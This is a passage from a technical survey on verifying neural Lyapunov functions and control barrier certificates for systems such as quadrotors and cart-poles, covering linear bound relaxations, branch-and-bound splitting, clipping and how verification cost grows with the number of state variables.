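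The same loss can occur inside a single activation's slope. The slope of a sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), which never exceeds ¼, but if σ and 1 − σ are treated as independent factors between 0 and 1, their product can only be bounded by 1. Li and colleagues therefore bound the slope directly rather than multiplying bounds on the two factors.

### A cancellation that the planes miss

The following example is an original calculation, not a result from the literature. Its exact answer is known, so the slack is easy to measure. Let V = ½‖x‖², half the squared distance from a target at the origin, and let the closed loop be

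ẋ = (−λI + S)x.

The term −λI pulls every variable towards zero at rate λ. The matrix S is skew-symmetric, so S_ij = −S_ji and the diagonal is zero. Every off-diagonal entry is s or −s. S rotates the state around the target without changing its distance from it.

The gradient of V is x, so V changes at the rate

x·(−λI + S)x = −λ‖x‖².

S drops out because S_ij x_i x_j cancels S_ji x_j x_i for every pair of variables. V therefore falls everywhere except at the target, no matter how strong the rotation is.

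Real drones have couplings of this kind. In the full quadrotor model, gyroscopic effects transfer rotational energy between axes. With Li and colleagues' parameters, the angular acceleration includes the term −0.80ω_yω_z about the x axis and +0.80ω_xω_z about the y axis, where ω is the angular velocity. If V is the rotational energy, the contributions of these two terms to its rate of change cancel exactly.

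Now take a cube of states centred at (c, …, c) with half-width ρc, where c is positive and ρ is between 0 and 1. The cube excludes the target, and V falls throughout it. To prove this, the verifier bounds the n products x_i f_i, where f_i is row i of the dynamics. The radius of x_i is ρc. Since f_i contains λ times one variable and s times each of the other n − 1, with various signs, its radius is (λ + (n − 1)s)ρc. At the centre, the slack of all n products adds up to

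n(λ + (n − 1)s)(ρc)².

Linear bounds preserve part of the cancellation. The linear parts of the n averaged planes sum to −2λc(x₁ + … + x_n) + λnc², which does not contain s. But the slack is computed from radii, which are always positive, so every coupling increases the slack, whatever the coupling's sign.

The total bound is largest at the corner nearest the target, where every variable equals (1 − ρ)c. Its value there is

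λnc²[(1 + κ)ρ² + 2ρ − 1], where κ = (n − 1)s/λ.

The verifier can prove that V falls only if the bracket is negative, which means

ρ < (√(2 + κ) − 1)/(1 + κ).

An exact bound would work for every ρ below 1. For s = λ, the limits are as follows:

| System | Largest ρ with averaged planes | Ceiling on ρ for any choice of planes |
|---|---|---|
| No coupling (s = 0), any n | 0.414 | 1 |
| n = 2 | 0.366 | 0.707 |
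| n = 6 | 0.274 | 0.408 |
| n = 12 | 0.217 | 0.289 |

The last column separates the loss due to averaging from the loss due to dependence. Without coupling, one of the two upper planes is exact at the corner nearest the target, so a verifier that picks it can prove the decrease for every ρ below 1. Choosing better planes helps much less with coupling, because all the planes have the same slack at the centre of the cube, where the true rate is −λnc². Once ρ reaches 1/√(1 + κ), that slack is at least as large as the true decrease, so the proof must fail. When s = λ, this limit on ρ is 1/√n.

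With 11 variables and signs arranged so that every row of S sums to zero, averaged planes work for ρ up to 0.22, but interval bounds work only for ρ below 1/11, or about 0.09.

In the example, each entry of the gradient depends on a single variable, which makes the gradient easier to bound. When V is a network, ∂V/∂x_i usually depends on all n variables, so the radius of the first factor can grow with n, not just that of the second.

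Since ρ measures the cube's size relative to its distance from the target, the usable cells shrink as they approach the target and never reach it, as in the earlier one-variable example. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) treats the region around the target separately. There, the leading terms of the dynamics dominate, and a bound on the remaining terms is enough to prove that V falls. A solver or a bound-propagation verifier then only has to check the shell outside that region. Together, the two steps prove convergence to the target itself, not just to a small neighbourhood of it.

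### Cancelling terms before bounding them

Multiplying out the expression before bounding it removes the loss in the example. The coefficient of x_i x_j becomes S_ij + S_ji, which is zero, so only −λ(x₁² + … + x_n²) remains. Replacing each square by its tangent at the lower end of the interval gives an upper bound of −λn(1 − ρ)²c², which is the true maximum for any number of variables and any coupling strength.

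A verifier can achieve the same result without doing algebra if the engineer writes the graph so that it computes x_i x_j once and uses the result in both places. CROWN's backward pass sums all the coefficients of a node before relaxing it, so s and −s cancel and the product never needs a plane. The usual code multiplies the gradient by the velocity entry by entry, so x_i x_j is not a node in its graph, which contains only x_i f_i, with the coupling inside f_i.

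Collecting terms removes only the looseness caused by repeated products. Even when each pair of variables occurs once, bounding a sum term by term can be looser than bounding the whole sum. *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (2015) identifies the sums of products for which both approaches give the same bounds.

This algebra is rarely available for a neural certificate, because each entry of its gradient is a long chain of slopes and weights rather than a short formula with matching terms. If training has produced a V that resembles an energy, the couplings may nearly cancel in value, but this can't be seen from the graph's structure.

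One alternative is to bound a larger piece of the calculation at once. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) note in *Closing the Loop* that linear bound propagation relaxes a fixed library of primitive operations and then combines the results. They instead build one pair of linear bounds for a whole function of several variables, starting from bounds at the points of a grid. They apply this method to the dynamics of discrete-time systems, not to a certificate's rate of change. A grid over n variables has at least 2ⁿ points, so bounding all of ∇V(x)·f(x) this way would take a lot of computation for a function of 12 variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also avoids relaxing each operation separately, by using Taylor expansions with bounds on the first and second derivatives.

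### Sparse couplings

In the example, the number of variables affects ρ only through the number of couplings per variable. If each variable interacts with k others instead of all n − 1, then κ = ks/λ. For k = 2 and s = λ, averaged planes work up to ρ = 1/3, whether the system has 6 variables or 600. The total slack still grows with n, but the true decrease grows at the same rate. The number of cells also still rises with dimension, because of splitting, not the planes.

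A drone's dynamics are fairly sparse. In the planar quadrotor, the rates of change of p, q and θ are themselves state variables, and the three accelerations depend only on the tilt and the thrusts. In the full model, the position rates are equally simple, and each angular acceleration contains at most one product of angular velocities plus a torque.

The controller removes much of this sparsity. A network computes each thrust from the whole state, so in the closed loop all three accelerations of the planar quadrotor can depend on all six variables. In the full model, thrusts or torques enter six of the twelve equations. Half the rows are therefore potentially dense in both cases, and a fully connected V makes the gradient dense too. How much this loosens the bounds in practice depends on the trained weights, since a dependence with a small weight adds little to a radius.

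### What discrete time avoids, and what it adds

The discrete-time condition V(g(x)) − V(x) < 0 contains no gradient, so its computation graph has neither the products of slopes nor the n products of gradient entries and velocities. The graph consists only of the controller, the dynamics and V, applied in sequence, and the subtraction of V(x).

This graph does not have to contain any multiplication of varying quantities. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Lyapunov benchmark that replaces the planar quadrotor's equations with a shallow ReLU network trained to imitate them. ReLU is then the only nonlinear operation left, so standard network verifiers can handle the benchmark. However, a proof covers only the network and not the original equations, unless someone also bounds the difference between them.

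Discrete time has its own source of slack. For short time steps, the difference between V(g(x)) and V(x) shrinks in proportion to the step, but the slack in the bounds on the two values does not.

Take ẋ = −x again, with V = ½x². A simple discretisation with step h gives x_{t+1} = (1 − h)x_t, and the change in V is ½[(1 − h)² − 1]x². Suppose a verifier bounds the two squares separately with the best possible straight lines. A short calculation shows that it can prove the decrease on an interval from (1 − ρ)c to (1 + ρ)c only if

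ρ < √(1 − (1 − h)²),

which is about √(2h) for small h. With h = 0.05, the limit is 0.31, and with h = 0.01 it is 0.14. In continuous time, the better McCormick plane works for every ρ below 1. A designer who shortens the step to follow the motion more closely therefore makes each cell harder to prove.

Discretising the coupled example in the same way gives a similar result. Let λ = s = 1 and h = 0.05, and choose the signs so that the rows of S are perpendicular. No choice of straight-line bounds on the squares then works for ρ above 0.31 at n = 2, or above 0.18 at n = 12. The continuous-time limits are higher, at 0.71 and 0.29, but fall faster as n grows.

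These figures make continuous time look better than it would with a neural V, because the gradient of a quadratic V has no layers. With a neural V, every product of slopes in the gradient also loosens the bound on the continuous condition. Li and colleagues attribute their difficulties with larger systems to multiplications. On the planar quadrotor, their continuous-time verifier could prove only that trajectories never leave one particular level set, not that they converge.

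Their experiments don't show how much of that difficulty came from the products. The region of attraction they estimated for this drone had about 150,000 times the volume of the largest one from the discrete-time methods they compared against, and a larger region is harder to verify under either condition. Separating the two effects would require verifying the same controller and the same V on the same region under both conditions.

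## How does dimension multiply the cost of loose bounds?

A verifier makes up for loose bounds by splitting the box into smaller cells, which must be small in every state variable. If looser bounds force each side of a cell to be half as long, the verifier needs 4 times as many cells for a pendulum with two state variables, which hardly matters, but 4,096 times as many for a quadrotor with twelve, which can make verification impossible.

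### Splitting the box

The splitting procedure is branch-and-bound. A typical run on a box of states goes as follows:

1. Put the whole box on a list of open cells.
2. Take a batch of cells off the list and bound them all in parallel.
3. Discard every cell whose bounds prove the condition.
4. Search the other cells for a counterexample, and stop with "falsified" if one turns up.
5. Cut each of those cells in two, put both halves on the list and go back to step 2.

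An empty list means "verified".

Step 5 needs a rule for choosing which variable to cut, and the simplest is to halve the longest edge. This guarantees that cells eventually become small in every direction, but the choice depends on the units. In the box that Li and colleagues use for the planar quadrotor, angular velocity ranges from -88.8 to 88.8 radians per second, and no other variable exceeds 20.4 in magnitude. The rule would halve the angular velocity three times before cutting any other variable. In revolutions per second, the angular velocity limit is 14.1, so the rule would start with the vertical speed instead.

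A sensitivity-based rule uses the linear bound a·x + b that the verifier has just computed. It scores each variable by |aᵢ|rᵢ, which is how far that variable alone can raise the bound above its value at the centre of the cell, and cuts the one with the highest score. This takes almost no extra computation, but it can miss a variable whose cut would tighten the bound. For example, when x₁ runs from −1 to 1, the lowest straight line above x₁² is the constant 1, so x₁ has a coefficient of zero and its score is zero. Yet a cut at zero would reduce the largest gap between the line and the curve from 1 to ¼. A verifier can avoid this mistake by trying every cut and keeping the best, but this requires 2n extra bounds per cell, or 24 for a twelve-state system.

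Yang and colleagues changed the rule for choosing cuts in α,β-CROWN to favour those through the target state. The bounds must be tightest there because the change in V shrinks to zero.

### Counting the cells

The number of cells a proof needs depends on how fast the slack shrinks as the cells get narrower. For the earlier system x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t with V = x², interval bounds on the two squares give a slack of 0.81h + 0.81h² on the cell from 0.5 to 0.5 + h. Bounding 0.81x² from above by a chord and x² from below by its tangent at the middle of the cell reduces the slack to h²/4.

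| Cell width h | Interval slack | Linear slack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.0006 |

The true maximum is −0.0475 in both cases, so the intervals only just succeed on the narrower cell, while the lines succeed easily on both.

The same pattern holds for smooth functions in general. Interval bounds have an error proportional to the ranges they treat as independent, and those ranges shrink like h. A linear bound follows the function's slope, so its error comes only from curvature and shrinks like h². The gap between the McCormick planes also shrinks like h², because it is the product of two radii. Researchers in global optimisation call the exponent of h the convergence order, so interval bounds have order one and linear bounds have order two.

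ReLU networks are a partial exception. In a cell where a neuron is unstable, the gap between the line and the kink shrinks only in proportion to h. These cells make up a shrinking share of the box as splitting continues, but the verifier has to cut them more finely than the rest.

Suppose now that F is at most −m everywhere in a box with sides of length 1. A proof needs slack below m in every cell. If the interval slack is C₁h and the linear slack is C₂h², a uniform grid needs about

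(C₁/m)ⁿ cells with interval bounds and (C₂/m)^(n/2) cells with linear bounds.

When C₁/m and C₂/m are both 100, that means 100 cells per side for intervals and 10 for lines:

| State variables | Interval bounds | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10² |
| 6 | 10¹² | 10⁶ |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 10¹² |

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for the planar quadrotor that work out to about 12,500 cells per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, 10⁶ cells take 80 seconds, 10¹² take two and a half years, and the 10²⁴ in the last row would take 2.5 trillion years. Interval bounds are faster to compute per cell, but not nearly fast enough to make up the difference.

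The second formula also shows how much a tighter bound of the same order reduces the number of cells. Halving C₂ divides the number by 2 at n = 2, by 8 at n = 6 and by 64 at n = 12. Extra computing power helps less as n grows. A thousand times as much allows cells 32 times narrower at n = 2, but only 1.8 times narrower at n = 12. At n = 12, cutting C₂ to a third helps about as much as using a thousand graphics processors instead of one.

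The order also helps explain why dReal is slow. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* describes it as using only zeroth-order information, meaning a function's values but not its slopes, so its slack should shrink only in proportion to h.

### Why real runs need fewer cells than the grid

Branch-and-bound uses fewer cells than a uniform grid because it makes them small only where necessary. In the one-variable example, intervals covered the states from 0.01 to 1 with 44 cells. A uniform grid fine enough for the left end would need nearly 900.

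The either-or form of the condition also helps, because cells where V is above the chosen level need no proof of decrease, and those cells fill most of the box. Li and colleagues found that the region of attraction took up less than 1 percent of the box for their cart-pole. For the planar quadrotor, the share calculated from their figures is about 0.2 percent.

None of this removes the exponential growth. Suppose only 1 percent of the box has the small margin assumed in the table, and one cell as large as the box would be enough everywhere else. At n = 12, linear bounds would still need about 10¹⁰ cells instead of 10¹², because the difficult 1 percent needs cells a tenth as wide as the box in every direction.

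The constants C₁ and C₂ can also grow with n, because each variable may interact with more of the others. In the skew-symmetric example, a cell's half-width along each axis could be at most a fraction ρ of its centre's distance from the target along that axis. With averaged McCormick planes, ρ was 0.414 without couplings. When every pair of variables was coupled, it fell to 0.366 at n = 2, 0.274 at n = 6 and 0.217 at n = 12.

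The number of cells that fill a given region grows like (1/ρ)ⁿ. The couplings therefore multiply the count by (0.414/0.366)², or about 1.3, at n = 2, by about 12 at n = 6, and by about 2,300 at n = 12. The cells at n = 12 are still more than half as wide as they would be without couplings, but the count increases so much because the ratio of the two widths, 1.9, is raised to the twelfth power.

By the same calculation, the factor at n = 12 drops from 2,300 to about 14 if each variable interacts with only two others. Replacing averaged planes with the best ones can reduce the number of cells by at most a factor of about 30, because no choice of planes works beyond ρ = 0.289. In the 11-variable version, interval bounds work only up to ρ = 1/11 and need about 20,000 times as many cells as averaged planes.

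### The margin near the target

Both formulas assumed a fixed margin m, but the true decrease shrinks to zero at the target.

In the one-variable and coupled examples, the permitted width of a cell is proportional to its distance from the target. If we halve the distance, the same arrangement of cells fits at half the size, so each halving of the gap around the target adds the same number of cells. An adaptive verifier can therefore get close to the target with relatively few cells, whereas a uniform grid would need 2ⁿ times as many cells for each halving. But the cells never reach the target, so the engineer still has to leave out a small set around it.

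There is sometimes a second reason for leaving it out, which is that the condition is actually false there. Li and colleagues' V is a network with a sigmoid on its output, and nothing in that form puts its minimum exactly at the target x*. If the gradient of V at x* is not zero, then close to x* the rate of change of V is approximately

∇V(x*)·A(x − x*),

where A is the matrix that describes the dynamics near the target. This expression changes sign as x passes through x*. Unless the product of A and the gradient happens to vanish, V rises on one side of the target, however close we look. Tighter bounds are no help with that.

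What the proof guarantees depends on how the set is left out. According to Li and colleagues, Yang and colleagues cut out a small rectangle. Li and colleagues cut out the set where V ≤ c₁, which lets their theorem also guarantee that a trajectory entering this set never leaves it. The tutorial by Li and colleagues instead checks that V(g(x)) − 0.9V(x) is below a small tolerance, 10⁻⁶. While the state stays in the box, repeatedly applying V(g(x)) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶ brings the bound on V down towards 10⁻⁵ but no lower.

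The omitted sets are small by volume. Li and colleagues put them at less than 0.1 percent of the region of attraction for the two-state systems and 0.003 percent for the cart-pole. In several dimensions, however, a small share of the volume can span a much larger share of the width. If the omitted set has roughly the same shape as the region, 0.003 percent of the volume in four dimensions corresponds to about 7 percent of the width in each direction.

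### What Li and colleagues could verify

The continuous-time results of Li and colleagues show how quickly verification times can rise. They timed their extended version of α,β-CROWN against dReal on controllers from their own training method:

| System | States | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, larger torque limit | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
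| Pendulum, smaller torque limit | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.9 s |
| Path tracking, larger input limit | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Path tracking, smaller input limit | 2 | 142 s | 3.7 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | no answer | 76,443 s |
| Planar quadrotor, thin band only | 6 | no answer | 209,504 s |

They report a speedup over dReal of 40 to 10,000 times, although their own times for path tracking with the larger limit show a speedup of about 30. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since dReal runs only on CPUs and α,β-CROWN uses a GPU.

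In the table, every two-state proof takes less than four seconds, but the proof for the four-state cart-pole takes 21 hours. Training took more than 15 minutes for every two-state system, so the proof added little to the total time. For the cart-pole, training took about two hours on average, a tenth of the proof time.

These are single timings of different networks on different regions, so we can't infer from them how the time depends on n alone. Two-state runs of three or four seconds may also be mostly start-up time, which would make the jump look smaller than it is.

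Some of the reduction in computation came from not having to run the verifier repeatedly. The condition applies between two levels of V, c₁ and c₂, and the levels that will work aren't known in advance. Yang and colleagues find their single level by bisection, which requires a full verification for every candidate. Li and colleagues adjust the levels during one run. When some cells in a batch fail, the program searches the worst of them for a counterexample. If it finds one, it moves the nearer level just far enough to exclude that state. Cells already proved remain valid because narrowing the band only reduces the set of states where the condition must hold.

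The planar quadrotor result is much weaker than the others. Li and colleagues verified the decrease of V only where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. This proves that a trajectory starting with V ≤ 0.2 can never leave that region, because V would have to rise through a band where it decreases, but it doesn't prove convergence. Gradient search had found no violations between levels of 0.096 and 0.89, a range about 80,000 times as wide as the verified band.

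The band is hard to verify even though it is thin, because it runs along the whole surface where V = 0.2. In a six-dimensional state space that surface has five dimensions, so thinning the band removes at most one of the six factors in the cell count. The cells are also much thicker than the band. A typical cell on the surface contains states with V well below 0.2 and well above 0.20001, and a plain verifier has to show that V falls at all of them or keep splitting the cell.

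### Fallbacks, and a certificate that no bound could prove

Where Li and colleagues could not formally verify a system, they used two weaker checks. The first is projected gradient search, used here to look for a state that maximizes the smallest of three numbers: the rate of change of V, V − c₁ and c₂ − V. If all three are positive, the state lies inside the band and V is rising there, so it is a counterexample. The search found no counterexamples for any of their three six-state systems: the planar quadrotor, the PVTOL drone model and a ducted fan.

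The second check simulates trajectories from randomly chosen states in the region and tests whether they converge. It works in any number of dimensions because each simulation is independent and n affects only the time for one step, but it provides the least information about V.

The 12-state quadrotor passed only the trajectory check. Longer gradient searches kept finding states that actually violated the condition, so it was false as stated. Even a bound with no slack would have returned "falsified".

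This result is therefore poor evidence of how much loose bounds hinder verification in twelve dimensions. Li and colleagues attribute their trouble with verifying larger systems to slack in the bounds on products. That is plausible for the six-state systems, where searches found no counterexamples. But the 12-state system first failed in training, because collecting counterexamples and retraining on them didn't remove them all. Possible remedies are to train the bounds themselves, which a later section discusses, or to verify a smaller region, if the violations lie near the edge of the current one.

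### The same drone in discrete time

For the planar quadrotor, Yang and colleagues proved the discrete-time decrease condition, and so convergence, where Li and colleagues could prove only invariance. They also verified controllers that receive only sensor readings and rely on a second network to estimate the state. The verifier then has to cover the true state and the estimation error together, which doubles the number of variables to split.

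However, Li and colleagues found that the regions Yang and colleagues' method produced for this drone had an average volume of 2.3, compared with 6.6 million for the regions from Li and colleagues' method. Li and colleagues' final box is also about 11 times as long on each side, on average. In six dimensions, that makes its volume about 1.6 million times as large, so it would need about 1.6 million times as many cells of the same size. A roughly 11-fold increase in the range of each variable could therefore account for the whole difference in difficulty between the two proofs.

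Each benchmark problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* also requires a proof over only part of a region, a randomly chosen ring between two levels of V. Proofs for a series of adjoining rings would together form a proof for everything between the innermost and outermost levels, provided that the state can't leave the box.

### Cutting cells with bounds already computed

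A plain verifier discards useful information when it fails to prove a cell. Suppose linear propagation gives F(x) ≤ a·x + b on a cell, and a·x + b is positive somewhere in it. The bound doesn't prove that F is negative on the whole cell, but it does prove it wherever a·x + b < 0, so only the part where a·x + b ≥ 0 still needs work. Zhou and colleagues reuse this inequality to reduce the work in the next round. They call the technique clipping, and it has two forms.

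Relaxed clipping shrinks the cell to the smallest box that contains the unproved part. Suppose the cell is the square from −1 to 1 in two variables and the unproved part is where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ must be at least −0.5, and the same holds with the variables exchanged. The new box runs from −0.5 to 1 in each variable and has 56 percent of the old area. Clipping with one such inequality takes a number of arithmetic steps proportional to n. Zhou and colleagues clip after cutting the cell in two, so that they can apply the parent cell's inequality to each half separately.

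In high dimensions, boxes fit slanted cuts poorly. Take a cube of n variables, each from −1 to 1, and a linear bound with equal coefficients that leaves the region x₁ + … + x_n ≥ t unproved. The smallest value of x₁ in that region is t − (n − 1), so relaxed clipping can't shrink the box until t is above n − 2. By then the unproved region is a small corner with less than 1/n! of the cube's volume. In two variables, the bound must prove half of the square before clipping starts to work. In six variables it must prove all but 1/720 of the cube, and in twelve, all but about two billionths. Real bounds usually have unequal coefficients, and clipping narrows the range of a variable with a dominant coefficient much sooner.

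Complete clipping avoids the box. The verifier keeps the inequality and uses it when it recomputes the range of each neuron's input. Suppose that input has the linear lower bound w·x + d. For any β ≥ 0 and any x in the unproved part,

w·x + d ≥ w·x + d − β(a·x + b),

because the subtracted term is not negative there. The right side is linear, so its minimum over the cell comes from the usual formula with centres and radii. The verifier then looks for the β that makes this minimum largest. As a function of β, the minimum is concave and made of straight pieces that meet at no more than n points, so the program can sort those points and find the best β exactly. With several inequalities, it adjusts one β at a time. That may stop short of the best bound, but the result is sound for any non-negative values.

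In the cube example with n = 12 and t = 0.5, relaxed clipping removes nothing. A ReLU neuron with input x₁ + … + x₁₂ is still unstable, because its input ranges from −12 to 12 over the whole cube. Complete clipping raises the lower end of that range to 0.5, which makes the neuron stable and its bound exact.

An ordinary linear-programming solver could do the same job, but much more slowly. Zhou and colleagues timed their method at 0.0028 seconds per round, against 2.47 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi limited to ten iterations. The average errors were similar: 0.00085 for their method and 0.0007 for Gurobi.

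Clipping suits the thin-band problem well. A counterexample there has to meet three requirements at once: V is not falling, V is at least 0.2 and V is at most 0.20001. Linear bounds turn each requirement into an inequality, and together they can confine the search to a thin slice of a thick cell. Zhou and colleagues ran the problem with a limit of three days, along with a second version that has a larger region and a band from 2.0 to 2.1:

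| Method | Planar quadrotor | Larger region |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | no answer | no answer |
| Relaxed clipping | 209,504 s, 2.63 billion cells | no answer |
| Complete clipping | 78,818 s, 1.11 billion cells | 104,614 s, 1.47 billion cells |

The time for relaxed clipping matches, to the second, the time Li and colleagues report for the planar quadrotor. Both papers use α,β-CROWN and share one author, Huan Zhang, so the earlier figure probably comes from a run that already used relaxed clipping. Zhou and colleagues also tested the cart-pole on the band from 0.2 to 0.20001, a narrower test than the proof between two well-separated levels that Li and colleagues describe.

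Clipping can reduce the time by a smaller proportion than the number of cells. On a set of 40 competition problems about the stability of neural controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of cells from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each cell took about 20 times as long. On another benchmark, nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of cells but took 80 percent longer than no clipping. For the planar quadrotor, the time per cell was about the same with either form of clipping, perhaps because bounding the gradient already took most of that time.

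The quadrotor counts also give a rough estimate for twelve variables. Complete clipping needed about 1.1 billion cells in six dimensions, as many as a uniform grid with 32 cells per side. A grid with the same resolution in twelve dimensions has 1.2 × 10¹⁸ cells, which would take nearly three million years to process at the same speed. Relaxed clipping's count corresponds to 37 cells per side. Going from 37 to 32 reduced the count by a factor of 2.4 in six dimensions and would reduce it by a factor of 5.6 in twelve.

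## How much do tighter bounds on derivatives gain?

Tighter bounds on a certificate's gradient have let verifiers prove much more of each problem, but have not yet let them handle systems with many more state variables. On a six-state quadrotor, a better bound on the slopes of the activations increased the share of cells a verifier could prove from 37.5 to 92.8 percent, but a safety proof needs every cell. The four methods compared here have produced complete proofs only for systems with up to four states, apart from the thin-band proof for the planar quadrotor.

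### The slope of a single neuron

The slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(z), is a bell-shaped function of the neuron's input z. It peaks at 1 when z = 0 and falls towards 0 on both sides. The sigmoid's slope has the same shape.

Li and colleagues bound this bell-shaped slope directly with straight lines above and below it, instead of combining bounds on tanh and a square. The right lines depend on where the interval for z lies, because the curve bends downwards between its two inflection points, at about ±0.66 for tanh, and upwards outside them.

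- If the whole interval lies between the inflection points, the lower line joins the two ends of the curve and the upper line is a tangent.
- If the whole interval lies to one side of both points, the upper line joins the ends and the lower line is a tangent.
- If the interval crosses an inflection point, the verifier looks for the tangent that passes through one end of the curve. If that tangent touches the curve inside the interval, the verifier uses a tangent there or further from that end. Otherwise it joins the two ends.

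As z increases from 0 to 2, the slope of tanh falls from 1 to 0.07. The table compares four ways of bounding this slope over that range. Its figures are original calculations, with any free tangent points placed where the papers suggest or at midpoints.

| Bounds on the slope | Lower | Upper | Average gap | Range allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed from tanh and a square | 0.67 − 0.40z | 1.23 − 0.46z | 0.50 | −0.14 to 1.23 |
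| Lines from Li and colleagues | 0.64 − 0.30z | 1.05 − 0.45z | 0.27 | 0.03 to 1.05 |
| Parallel lines from Vertovec and colleagues | 0.86 − 0.46z | 1.06 − 0.46z | 0.20 | −0.07 to 1.06 |
| Exact range | 0.07 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 to 1 |

Bounding the bell directly cuts the average gap roughly in half. Vertovec and colleagues get a smaller gap by giving both lines the slope of the chord between the ends and shifting each line until it touches the curve. But their lower line drops below zero at z = 2, although the slope of tanh is always positive. The exact range includes only positive slopes, but it allows any slope from 0.07 to 1 at every z, so it doesn't capture how the slope falls as z rises.

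Li and colleagues do not report a verification run with the composed bounds, so we can't tell how much the direct lines contributed to the speed of their verification.

### Keeping the state in the product

A barrier proof needs a lower bound on ∇h(x)·f(x), so the verifier must still multiply the bounds on the gradient by bounds on the dynamics. BBV, a branch-and-bound verifier introduced in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023), bounds the network and its gradient with CROWN. Hu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (2024) that BBV then multiplies intervals, which discards the factors' dependence on the state. Their method keeps that dependence in one of the two factors.

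It works for ReLU networks. Every neuron's slope is 0 or 1, so each gradient entry p has constant bounds over a cell, d ≤ p ≤ D. The dynamics get linear bounds from a Taylor expansion, which approximates them by a straight line and adds a margin for the curvature. If q is a rate of change that is linear in the state, then

pq ≥ d·max(q, 0) + D·min(q, 0).

The right side is a small ReLU network whose input is the state. CROWN can bound the sum of these terms together with αh(x), so contributions from the same state variable can still cancel.

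Hu and colleagues verify control barrier functions, so they need only one suitable input for each state. In their systems, the rate of change of h is linear in the input, so the best input in a box of allowed inputs is always at one of its corners. The verifier picks a corner for each cell and proves the condition for that input.

They also check the condition only on the boundary of the safe set, where h = 0, because a trajectory has to cross the boundary to leave. They divide the state space into a grid and verify the cells that contain part of the boundary, which are only a fraction of all the cells.

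The main measure in their experiments is the verified rate, the share of these boundary cells that a method proves within a fixed number of splits. With α = 0.5 and ordinary training, the results were:

| System | States | BBV | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car (a vehicle with a position and a heading) | 3 | 49.2% | 72.9% |
| Point robot | 4 | 35.5% | 40.1% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 31.9% | 38.2% |

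The improvement is large for the Dubins car and small for the other two systems. The best rate for the quadrotor in any setting was 47.5 percent. With unlimited splitting on the car at α = 0.1, both methods eventually proved every boundary cell. The new method was faster on the smallest network but not always on the largest, where BBV's interval arithmetic took less time per cell.

The usual safety theorem assumes that h has a gradient everywhere, but a ReLU barrier has none at its kinks, so a proof needs an additional argument for trajectories that cross or follow a kink. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for verifying these barriers. Smooth activations avoid the problem, but their slopes vary with the state even within a small cell, so constant bounds on the gradient are never exact.

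### Linear bounds through every layer

Vertovec and colleagues keep the state in both factors. They use the parallel lines from the table to bound every slope, and averaged McCormick planes to bound every product, including the final product with the dynamics.

The method completed the proof for all six test systems, of which four had two states, one had three, and the cart-pole had four. dReal solved only two of the six, in 635 and 1,820 seconds, while linear bounds took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on the same networks. Verifying the largest network, which had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds. The longest run examined three million regions in 36 minutes on a consumer graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

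Vertovec and colleagues check the barrier condition with α = 1 throughout the set where h ≥ 0, not only on its boundary. They skip a region only if a certified upper bound on h is negative throughout it. The same linear bounds can also disprove a barrier, because the condition must fail wherever h ≥ 0 and the upper bound on the condition's value is negative.

Their regions are simplices, the higher-dimensional equivalents of triangles, instead of boxes. The verifier splits a simplex along its longest edge, which need not be parallel to any axis. They chose this shape because the barrier condition mixes several state variables, so cuts along single axes are less effective. However, the standard way to divide an n-dimensional box into simplices produces n! of them. Before the verifier splits any simplices, there are already 24 for a four-state cart-pole and about 479 million for a twelve-state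 quadrotor.

### Exact ranges for the slopes

LightCROWN takes the opposite approach and replaces the lines that bound each activation's slope with the slope's exact range (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*). A different group introduced CROWN. For tanh, finding the exact range takes almost no computation, because the smallest slope is at the end of the input interval further from zero, and the largest is 1 if the interval contains zero and otherwise the slope at the nearer end. For other smooth activations, the verifier also checks the few points where the slope has a peak or a trough.

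The algorithm, which needs no tuning, then works backwards through the network with intervals. At each layer, it multiplies the current interval for every gradient entry by the interval for the slope, then by the weights, choosing lower or upper ends according to sign. It ends with an interval for each entry of the gradient and combines these intervals with linear bounds on the dynamics.

Zhang and colleagues compared LightCROWN with BBV and with a CROWN baseline, which they made by removing the ReLU-specific parts from Hu and colleagues' code. They trained some networks normally and others on the worst states that a gradient search could find, which they call adversarial training. These are the verified rates for α = 0:

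| System | States | CROWN, regular | LightCROWN, regular | CROWN, adversarial | LightCROWN, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 91.1% | 91.1% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Dubins car | 3 | 83.4% | 86.0% | 75.6% | 90.5% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 48.8% | 71.2% | 37.5% | 92.8% |

LightCROWN was also faster on the quadrotor, taking 903 seconds instead of 1,503 after adversarial training. The gain is largest for the quadrotor, which has the most states, but it also had the coarsest grid, with 6 intervals per variable against 50 for the car and 600 for the pendulum. We therefore can't separate the effect of dimension from the effect of cell size.

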